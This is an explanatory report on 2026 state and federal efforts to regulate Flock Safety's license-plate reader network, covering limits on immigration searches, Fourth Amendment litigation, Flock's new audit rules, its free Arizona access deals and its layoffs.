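| What police may search for | Felonies, gross misdemeanors, stolen cars, missing or wanted people | Any crime, most noncriminal violations, missing or wanted people, uninsured or unregistered cars | Specific criminal investigations, stolen cars, missing or wanted people | No list, only forbidden purposes |
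| Federal agencies | Only as a court proceeding requires | Specific data for a permitted purpose, no ongoing access | With a judge's warrant, or to check a possible terrorist-list match | Not if the data may serve immigration enforcement |
| Police in other states | Only as a court proceeding requires | Specific data for a permitted purpose, no ongoing access | Three neighboring states on a written promise, others as for federal agencies | On a written promise |
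| Checks | Yearly internal audit, logs kept two years | Monthly and quarterly audits by the vendor, published | Usage reports, public logs without plate data | Yearly report to the state |
| Penalties | Gross misdemeanor for willful misuse; injured people can sue | People can sue vendors | People can sue agencies and vendors; vendors risk $2,500 per violation | $10,000 or actual damages per intentional violation, whichever is greater |

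Flock's default storage period is now shorter than the legal limits, so the limits affect only departments that choose to keep data for longer. American Immigration Council and IRIS's *Washington Enacts the Driver Privacy Act* notes that the ACLU of Washington, among others, considered the 21-day limit a compromise.

Washington's law also bars police from collecting plate data at schools, courts, places of worship, food banks and certain clinics. Police must register their systems with the state attorney general, and an alert alone no longer justifies a stop.

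### Would the laws have stopped the 2025 searches?

Washington State's new law allows only state and local agencies direct access to police license-plate systems, which excludes the Border Patrol. Oregon forbids "unrestricted or ongoing access" for any agency from outside the state, and Connecticut requires federal agents to get a warrant for the particular data they want.

New Mexico's law is harder to interpret. It bars access for "non-law enforcement officers or agencies", and its definition of a law enforcement agency covers only state, local and tribal bodies and some private ones. Read literally, the law would bar the FBI as well as the Border Patrol, which lawmakers may not have intended. On a looser reading, the Border Patrol could get access by promising not to use the data for immigration enforcement, unless the police had reason to believe it would.

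Washington's law also has a gap in its wording, because it defines a local agency to include "every county, city, town" without requiring it to be in Washington. El Cajon has used similar wording in California's law to defend sharing data with Texas and Florida. The argument would be weaker in Washington, because an outside agency would also need authority under the act to collect plate data, and the vendor rules refer to "the authorized Washington agency."

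Back-door access probably came through National Lookup. Washington State now holds Flock partly responsible for how data is shared. Flock must keep all sharing with unauthorized agencies off by default, and it may not make changes that could alter sharing permissions without the police department's knowledge or explicit consent. Violating these rules counts as an unfair business practice under the state's consumer protection law. The rules address the kind of problem Mountain View said it had.

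Oregon has no such rule on defaults, but it requires vendors to send each department a monthly audit listing every police agency with access. The department has two days to publish the audit or let the vendor do so. A department could still miss a wrong setting, but anyone who read the audit could find it within weeks, whereas Mountain View's statewide sharing lasted 17 months.

Oregon's sharing rules may not apply right away to departments with older contracts. These departments may keep using their systems under the existing terms until renewal. The law explicitly requires them to follow the rules on permitted uses and storage in the meantime, but not the rules on sharing.

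Connecticut lets police join a national network only if every participant signs a declaration that it will obey Connecticut's restrictions. Even then, another agency needs a documented, case-specific request to get bulk or automatic access. The legislature had also required police to forbid vendors from storing different agencies' plate data together, which would have been hard to reconcile with Flock's central database. According to Chen, a second act removed that requirement.

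New Mexico relies mainly on written promises, the kind that 47 agencies gave Illinois and then broke, but it can at least fine violators.

"Side door" searches, which police officers run for ICE, are the hardest to prevent because the officers have valid logins. The laws differ most in how they treat these searches.

- In Washington the officer commits a crime if the misuse is willful. The immigration ban refers back to the Keep Washington Working Act, however, and that act restricts the sharing of personal information only in noncriminal matters, so a court may have to decide whether the ban covers immigration crimes.
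- Oregon lets police run some searches for federal agencies but makes the officer record which agency asked. Vendors must list these searches in a quarterly audit, which the public can see. When Medford police ran plates for an HSI analyst in 2021, the exchange became known only through emails.
- Connecticut forbids its police to help with civil or criminal immigration enforcement. Police in Massachusetts, New York and Rhode Island must promise the same. If one of them breaks the promise, a state council can order every Connecticut department to stop sharing with it.
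- New Mexico forbids an officer to pass on data that he reasonably believes may serve immigration enforcement, but does not require a stated purpose for each search.

All four laws would have barred the Dallas officer who typed "ICE+ERO" from lawfully searching cameras in their states. New Mexico's would have done so only through a promise or if the police knew his purpose. But an officer inside one of these states who types "investigation" and telephones the result to ICE would leave the same kind of log entry as before. Washington's law gives an auditor more information by requiring the log to include a case number, the offense type, the search terms and the searcher's name or username. Flock removed names and plates from its network audits in December 2025, so Washington departments now seem to need information that Flock had stopped giving them.

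### Who supported the laws, and which bills failed

The Bernalillo County sheriff supported New Mexico's law. Some Republicans voted for it, while others saw it as an attempt to undermine federal policy, according to the Albuquerque Journal's *Governor signs into law bill restricting sharing of license plate camera data*. The ACLU of New Mexico had found that thousands of immigration searches included the state's cameras, and so did a Texas sheriff's search for a woman who had an abortion. Connecticut's law followed a newspaper investigation that found thousands of similar immigration searches there, according to Stop Flock's *New Conn. law bars LE from sharing LPR data for immigration enforcement*.

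Flock publicly supported Oregon's law, which Willamette Week's *Flock Congratulates Oregon for Not Restricting Its Operations Too Much* (2026) took as a sign of how little the law would affect the company. But the law lets residents sue vendors such as Flock if they sell or misuse plate data, according to Nanguneri's *A new Oregon law regulates police use of license plate readers* (2026). To win damages, a driver has to show that the vendor acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

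Oregon's law says that new contracts must require "end-to-end encryption" of plate data, but it doesn't define the term. An amendment (Oregon Legislative Assembly, 2026) would have defined it to mean that only the data's owner could decrypt the records or let anyone else see them. The omission probably mattered to Flock, because under that definition it could not have read its customers' data or handed it over. Without the definition, a vendor can argue that weaker encryption is enough.

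As of June, a California bill would have limited storage of license-plate data and had the state justice department run random yearly audits of police systems (California Assembly Committee on Transportation's *SB 1013*, 2026). The Senate had passed the bill 28-9, but it died around the start of September. This was the fifth year in a row that the state had failed to enact new rules, according to CalMatters' *California kills bill regulating Flock cameras even as public rage grows* (2026). California therefore still relied on its 2015 law while disputing that law's meaning with El Cajon.

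### Texas and Florida

On the night of August 27, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop funding Flock cameras. WOAI's *TX Governor Greg Abbott Halts Funding for Flock Cameras* (2026) reported that he acted amid privacy concerns. The order applied only to state spending. It did not ban the cameras, and cities could still pay for them with their own money.

A spokesman for Abbott said most public money for the cameras came from the federal government. But Runnels (2026), in *Abbott blocks state agencies from spending money on Flock cameras*, reported that the state's Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, whose board Abbott mostly appoints, had given at least $30 million in grants and helped install at least 3,200 cameras since 2023. The Texas Tribune was about to publish an investigation of those grants when Abbott gave the order.

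The money came from a $1 fee on car insurance policies, which lawmakers had created to fight the theft of catalytic converters. They told the Tribune that nobody had discussed spending it on plate readers. Almost 1,200 of the cameras were for the state's Department of Public Safety, under a three-year, $15.9 million contract:

$15,900,000 ÷ 1,200 ÷ 3 ≈ $4,400 per camera per year.

A small town with ten cameras might need $44,000 a year to replace a grant of that size. After the state money stopped, Hewitt ended its contract and Stephens County dropped its plans for cameras. Flock responded that it supported "thoughtful legislation" that protects privacy and lets officers keep using its product.

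By September 2026 Florida had banned the cameras from state rights of way, the strips beside state roads where many of the poles stand. A city could in principle move its cameras to its own streets, but Panama City and Live Oak canceled their contracts instead, according to the Institute for Justice. In its entries for the two cities, the institute does not explain why the state imposed the ban.

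Neither measure regulates searches. The Texas Department of Public Safety ran immigration searches in 2025, and losing funding for new cameras would not stop it from searching data from the cameras that remained.

### The Ban Flock Act

Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced the Stop Flock Abuse Act on September 30, 2026. Senators Bernie Sanders and Jeff Merkley and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez released the Ban Flock Act on October 2. Despite their names, both bills cover every company's license-plate readers.

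Representative Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Sanders, Merkley Unveil Ban Flock Act* (2026) presents the bill as a way to end the spread of AI cameras that track Americans. The bill would bar federal agencies from using license-plate readers. It would also bar them from getting the readers' data, according to Scripps News' *New bill would bar federal government use of Flock cameras* (2026). People could sue the government if a federal agency violated their rights with the readers.

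The bill would not stop a town from running cameras that it pays for itself, but it is less clear how much federal money the town would risk. Smalley (2026), in *Bipartisan backlash to ALPRs grows as two high-profile bills are introduced*, describes the bill as preventing states that deploy the readers from receiving federal funding, which could mean only grants for cameras or much more. Losing only the camera grants would still matter if Abbott's spokesman was right about where most of the money comes from.

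The ban on federal access is the stronger part because it would bind ICE in every state. State laws can punish a local officer for helping ICE, but they cannot easily control what ICE asks for, and they have no force in states that encourage such help. If the federal ban covers results that a local officer passes along, it would also bar ICE from getting the data through local police. However, a driver could sue only after learning of the search, and a favor done by telephone may leave no record.

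Critics say the bill does too little. TechRadar's *'We cannot allow America to become a surveillance state'* quotes the view that it "should go beyond ALPRs". Local police could also keep tracking people for their own purposes, so the bill would not stop officers from stalking former partners.

Hawley's bill would keep the cameras but restrict how police use them. Bot Mutiny's *Hawley, Sanders Bills Target Flock License Plate Cameras* (2026), which draws on Smalley's reporting, lists a ten-day limit on storage, written approval before each search and routine audits by supervisors. The storage limit is stricter than any of the four states' limits. But by this account, the bill bans sharing data only with nongovernmental parties, so a police department could still share its data with ICE. The bill would also exempt drivers' data from public records requests. If that exemption covers search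 logs, it would block the kind of request that revealed the ICE searches in Danville.

Neither bill had become law by early December. If Congress does not pass them before its term ends on January 3, 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

### When do many sightings become a search?

Under the Fourth Amendment, police generally need a warrant to search. In 1983, the Supreme Court held that following a car on public roads is not a search, because anyone can see where it goes. The Court limited that idea in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), where investigators had obtained 127 days of a man's phone location records without a warrant. It ruled that this was a search because the records revealed the whole of his movements, not just a single trip.

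A plate database lies somewhere between the two cases. Each photograph shows only what a passerby could see, but a month of photographs may show where a driver sleeps, works, worships and sees a doctor. The Institute for Justice argues in two federal lawsuits, against Norfolk, Virginia, and San Jose, California, that police should need a warrant to search such a record.

Norfolk's case rests on how much its cameras miss. Even the plaintiff photographed more often averaged about 3.5 sightings a day, while the phone records in *Carpenter* gave about 101 locations a day. A driver could also go a long way without passing a camera. The plaintiffs can answer that a few sightings a day are enough to reveal a routine, especially when they come from the same places at the same hours.

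In January 2026 the federal district court ruled for Norfolk, finding that the cameras did not record enough of the drivers' movements to make their use a search. A state judge in the same city had reached the opposite conclusion in a 2024 criminal case, comparing the cameras to a tracking device on a car, but that ruling did not bind the federal court.

The drivers had some hope because of a 2021 precedent from the federal appeals court that covers Virginia. The court ruled against Baltimore's police, who had photographed most of the city from planes in daylight and kept the images for 45 days. But the planes could follow a car for a whole trip, while Norfolk's cameras photograph it only at scattered points.

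The Norfolk ruling depends on the number and placement of the cameras, which is a problem because the city could add cameras until a court would rule differently, and neither the police nor drivers would know exactly when that happened. It is also unclear which cameras a court should count. An officer using National Lookup in 2025 could query more than 80,000 cameras at once, and a ruling about one city's roads does not settle whether that was a search under the Fourth Amendment.

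The Institute still described both suits as active in August 2026, so the Norfolk case was presumably on appeal. San Jose is in a different federal circuit, and the court there does not have to follow the Norfolk decision. If appeals courts disagree, the Supreme Court may have to settle the question.

### What a warrant rule would change

If police needed a warrant, a judge would decide whether a search was justified, and the reason an officer typed into Flock would no longer be enough. The officer would have to show probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that the search would turn up evidence of a crime. Being in the country without permission is usually a civil matter, so an officer looking for someone to deport could not normally meet that standard. If the courts ruled that the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant, the rule would apply in Texas as well as Washington.

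Colorado's Senate Bill 26-070 would have required a warrant for historical location data, with exceptions such as parking enforcement and the driver's consent (Colorado General Assembly, 2026). Its sponsors, Judy Amabile and Lynda Zamora Wilson, dropped it on April 29, according to the Institute for Justice (2026), which had supported the bill.

The Colorado Association of Chiefs of Police opposed the bill. The version it criticized let police search the most recent 24 hours of data freely and required them to delete older data after four days. The chiefs argued that investigators often start with a partial plate or a vague description, which is too little for probable cause, and that a warrant can take days. This is a serious objection, because police often need to find a suspect's car before they have enough evidence to show a judge. It has less force for searches like the one in Johnson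 County, Texas, where deputies already had a name and searched a month of that person's movements. It also has little bearing on hot-list alerts, which give police a stolen car's current location.

Some of the new state laws already require warrants, but only in certain cases. Connecticut requires one from federal agencies and most outside police, and Washington requires one before its police can obtain plate data from private owners. Police in both states can still search their own cameras without a warrant.

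## August to December 2026: mandatory audits and layoffs at Flock

In most of the country, police can still search plate data without a warrant, so the main checks on searches are those that Flock and its customers impose. On August 13, 2026, Flock announced that it would require two checks that had been optional, an automatic review of officers' searches and a case number for each search. The company acted after The Washington Post reported that officers had used its system to stalk women (Capelouto, *Flock tightens guardrails*, 2026). The new rules also apply to searches that officers make for ICE.

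### Audit Assistance and the case-number rule

Flock introduced its review tool, Audit Assistance, in April 2026. The software looks for abnormal activity in an agency's searches and flags it for an administrator. According to Techlicious (2026), it might flag an officer who searches for the same plate under several case numbers. Under the new rules, if a user's activity meets certain criteria, Flock will also automatically suspend the account until an administrator has reviewed it. Langley did not list the criteria in his announcement.

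More than a third of Flock's customers had voluntarily turned the tool on by August, and police customers that hadn't had until the end of the year to do so. Flock had counted 5,000 police agencies in April, so roughly 3,000 may still have been without it.

The case-number rule has the same deadline. Officers can skip the number in an emergency, but Flock will flag every such search for review. In the misuse cases the Post examined, some officers had often looked up cars without entering anything that tied the search to an investigation, according to its report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

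EFF's *Too Little, Too Late* (2026) quotes Langley telling the BBC that groups such as EFF and the ACLU were right to want a case number. EFF replied that it had asked for more than that and wanted a warrant signed by a judge. It also asked what would stop Flock from reversing course. Washington State's new law would, because it requires a case number in the log. In states without such a law, Flock could drop its case-number rule at any time.

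### How well the tool works

Flock's best evidence for Audit Assistance comes from Bibb County, Georgia, where the sheriff credited the tool with exposing three former deputies. His office arrested them on accusations of tracking people they had personal relationships with. Langley wrote that reviews of flagged activity had been associated with several arrests.

The ACLU objected that nobody independent had evaluated Audit Assistance. Nobody knows how many officers misuse the system, so nobody can tell from the arrests whether the tool catches 95% of them or 5%. An outside evaluator could estimate this better by adding searches from known cases to ordinary logs and counting how many the tool finds. The test could include the searches of a former Milwaukee officer who, according to court documents described by WKBW, looked up his romantic partner's location 124 times.

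The evaluator would also need to count false alarms. The sheriff's office in Hall County, Georgia, reviewed 758 Flock searches and picked out 85 for further scrutiny, but some of those turned out to be for homicide and stolen-vehicle cases, according to ABC News' *Flock Safety cuts 28% of workforce, vows new safeguards* (2026). The article does not say whether the office used Audit Assistance. With automatic lockouts, a similar mistake could keep a detective out of the database during a homicide investigation.

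A flag's usefulness also depends on the administrator who reads it. An IT employee at the University of Georgia's police department, who had administrative access to the system himself, ran 85 unauthorized searches about a theft and a hit-and-run involving his wife. Security Management's *Clocking Flock* points out that many of the August changes depend on customers to enforce them.

That is a particular problem for searches made for ICE. Audit Assistance looks for unusual behavior, but in some departments helping ICE is routine. Florida's wildlife officers, for example, had their governor's support when they ran immigration searches. If the tool had flagged those searches, the officers' own agency would have reviewed the flag and probably found nothing wrong. Langley did not say that the owners of the cameras the officers searched would also get a flag.

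### An offense filter and shorter storage

Also in August, Flock said it would let each city choose the types of offense for which other agencies may search its cameras. In Langley's example, a city allows searches for stolen vehicles, missing people and violent crime but blocks searches for immigration enforcement.

The ACLU said this was nothing new, because officers had got past the 2025 filters by typing "investigation" or even "hehehe" as the reason. That objection is strongest for officers who are willing to lie. Unlike the older filters, the new one lets a city list what it permits. An officer hiding an immigration search would have to choose a permitted offense and, once the case-number rule applies, enter a case number. A supervisor could check both against the case file.

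The filter would work better against officers who openly state their purpose. But Flock did not make it mandatory, so a department can leave it off, as Twin Falls, Idaho, apparently did with the earlier filter.

The new seven-day storage default would limit how much of a driver's past movements a search can reveal, but existing customers keep their current storage period unless they choose to change it.

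Langley defended the shorter period by citing a finding that over 90% of searches without a full plate happen within a week. National Lookup accepts only full plates, so his figure excludes the nationwide searches that started the dispute. The ACLU quotes a broader claim from Flock, "roughly 90 percent of all searches", which would include those nationwide searches.

Flock announced Evidence Mode, which lets detectives preserve particular older records they still need for an active investigation. The ACLU welcomed the feature, provided it saves only results police consider evidence in a specific case. It warned that if the mode preserved all the data a search covered, Flock could keep plate records indefinitely. Langley's description, "specific ALPR data as evidence", suggests the narrower version.

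### What Flock said about federal access

Langley did not mention ICE, the Border Patrol or any other federal agency in his August 2026 announcement. He mentioned immigration enforcement once, as something a city could block. A year earlier, when he admitted the federal pilots, he had described the company's planned changes as a way "to work with federal law enforcement agencies" while respecting local values. In 2026 he stated only the general principle that customers own their data, "decide who can access it, and choose who they share it with."

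This description fits one-to-one sharing fairly well, since a police department can accept or refuse a request from one of Flock Safety's federal customers, but it fits poorly when a local officer searches on ICE's behalf. If police in Idaho share their cameras with police in Florida, and a Florida officer passes a result from those cameras to ICE, the Idaho department never chose to share anything with ICE.

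Flock's denials on its website cover only "direct" access. Langley acknowledged indirect access in 2022 and again in 2025, when he called it a local decision. The offense filter gives the camera's owner a say in that decision, but only if the owner uses the filter and the officer gives the real purpose.

West Virginia lawmakers spent the autumn seeking fuller answers from Flock as they considered regulating its cameras. They had asked about digital security, accuracy and data sharing, but the company sidestepped most of their concerns, according to Culvyhouse's *Flock Safety faces scrutiny from lawmakers over dodged questions* (2026). In October, four Republican members of a House committee wrote to Flock's chief legal officer, Dan Haley, asking for company representatives to return for questioning, according to the News and Sentinel's *House Republicans summon Flock Safety to hearings in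 November* (2026).

Haley and Matt Fanto, Flock's director of product security and privacy, testified by video on November 9. McElhinny (2026) reports in *Flock representatives go under legislative spotlight again* that much of the hour and a half of testimony concerned how police use the data, where the images go and who can see them. Haley acknowledged that several members were dissatisfied with a colleague's answers in August, but said he was confident the colleague had been honest.

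Delegate Kayla Young then asked how many customers Flock had in West Virginia. Haley first called it "a relatively small number" and, when she pressed him, said around 10 or 11. He did not know how many cameras they had but offered to find out. Records from Arizona showed ten days later that, even with an exact count of customers, the committee might not have known how many police agencies in West Virginia could search Flock's database.

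### Free access in Arizona

At least eight Arizona law enforcement agencies searched Flock's database without buying its cameras or having a paid contract. *Arizona Law Enforcement Quietly Tapped Flock's National Database Through No-Cost Deals* (Markovich, 2026) found more than 110,000 of their searches in about four years of audit logs. The site Have I Been Flocked? compiled those logs from public records requests, but it has logs from only a fraction of the agencies that use Flock, so the true number is probably much higher.

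The agencies, including the sheriffs' offices in Pima and Yavapai counties, got access through free agreements with Flock or through other agencies. Officials told Markovich that in some cases Flock had approached them to offer access.

Phoenix police ran more than 100,000 of the searches through the accounts of an estimated 200 or more officers. Jeri Williams, the police chief at the time, signed the agreement with Flock in June 2021, and it never went before the city council. The department already had plate readers from Motorola Solutions and could use that company's national search tool. A city spokesperson said Flock's cameras had helped solve murders and missing-person cases and identify suspects in the shooting of a police officer.

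Markovich's total covers searches for every purpose, so it does not show how many, if any, were for ICE. National Lookup was supposed to be reciprocal, but these agencies had no Flock cameras to share. A city that shared its records in exchange for other cities' records was also sharing them with police who contributed none.

Free access also weakens councils' control over police surveillance. At least 11 Arizona agencies have canceled Flock contracts, but a council cannot cancel a free agreement it does not know about. Lauren Kuby, a Democratic state senator, called the deals a "massive loophole". Phoenix police kept searching for months after letting their free agreement expire in the summer of 2026, and the city's spokesperson said Flock had been slow to remove their access.

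### From an $8.4 billion valuation to layoffs

Investors valued Flock at $8.4 billion in April 2026, according to *Flock is laying off 28% of its staff* (Primack, 2026). The surge in cancellations began three months later.

In October Flock offered its staff voluntary separation agreements. Primack reports that the company had around 1,600 employees beforehand and that the departures reduced this by 18%, which would leave about 1,310. On December 2 it announced that it would cut 28% of those who remained. Its notice to Georgia labor officials listed 391 permanent job cuts among 1,409 employees, about 100 more employees than Primack's figures imply. Perhaps some people who had agreed to leave were still on the payroll. By the notice's figures, the cuts would leave

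1,409 − 391 = 1,018 employees,

or about 36% fewer than before October.

Langley and his co-founder Paige Todd told employees that the past year had been "the most challenging we've faced" and that "some of these challenges are industry-wide, and some are specific to Flock." Flock attributed the layoffs to slower growth and the need to manage costs, according to DiRienzo's *Flock lays off 28% of staff, announces anti-abuse camera tech* (2026). It had already cut spending on software, travel and events.

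Cox (2026), in *Flock to Layoff More Than a Quarter of Staff*, reads the message as a tacit acknowledgment of the controversy that began with the searches run for ICE and the Texas abortion search. Those disclosures led reporters and residents to examine Flock much more closely, but few of the local governments that canceled after June cited immigration. Primack points to police misuse of the cameras, and Texas had stopped state agencies from paying for them.

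Slower growth also does not necessarily mean that Flock's sales fell. A company that hires for rapid expansion may have to cut jobs if it grows less than planned. Flock is private, so it does not have to publish figures showing how much revenue it lost to cancellations and how much to missed sales.

Flock Safety said in *An Important Update on Our Team* that it would refocus on drones, "responsible LPR" and community safety. Drones, its fastest-growing product line, can also read plates, so a city that gives up its fixed cameras could start collecting plate data again through a drone contract.

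### The December safeguard and the routes to the data

Alongside the layoffs, Flock announced a new product to protect its plate readers from misuse, due within weeks. ABC News reports that the company did not specify how the product would work. Cox describes it as a tool to curb abuse and mentions officers who spied on spouses and former girlfriends. If it mainly targets such officers, it may do little to prevent searches that officers run for ICE with their own department's approval.

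For now, only the rules that Flock has already described can be compared with the ways federal agents got plate data in 2025.

| Route in 2025 | Flock's later rules | What is still possible |
|---|---|---|
| A federal account searches through National Lookup | No federal accounts in statewide or national lookup since August 2025 | Nothing by this route, unless Flock changes the rule |
| A local agency shares directly with a federal one | A switch to end all federal sharing, since January 2026 | Access wherever the local agency agrees to it |
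| A local officer searches for ICE | Optional filters; mandatory case numbers by the end of 2026 | Searches of cameras without a filter, or under another offense type |
| A federal agent uses a local officer's password | Mandatory multi-factor authentication; lockouts for abnormal activity | A login that the officer approves, if the searches look normal |

The August rules would probably have helped most against the use of borrowed passwords. In the Louisville case, Audit Assistance might have flagged the sudden run of immigration searches on the detective's account. But the alert would have gone to his own department, which at first denied any misuse.

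The rules do less about a local officer who searches on ICE's behalf under his own name. To question such a search, the camera's owner would want to know who ran it and which car it targeted. Flock's network audits no longer show either, and Langley did not announce in August that Flock would restore those details.
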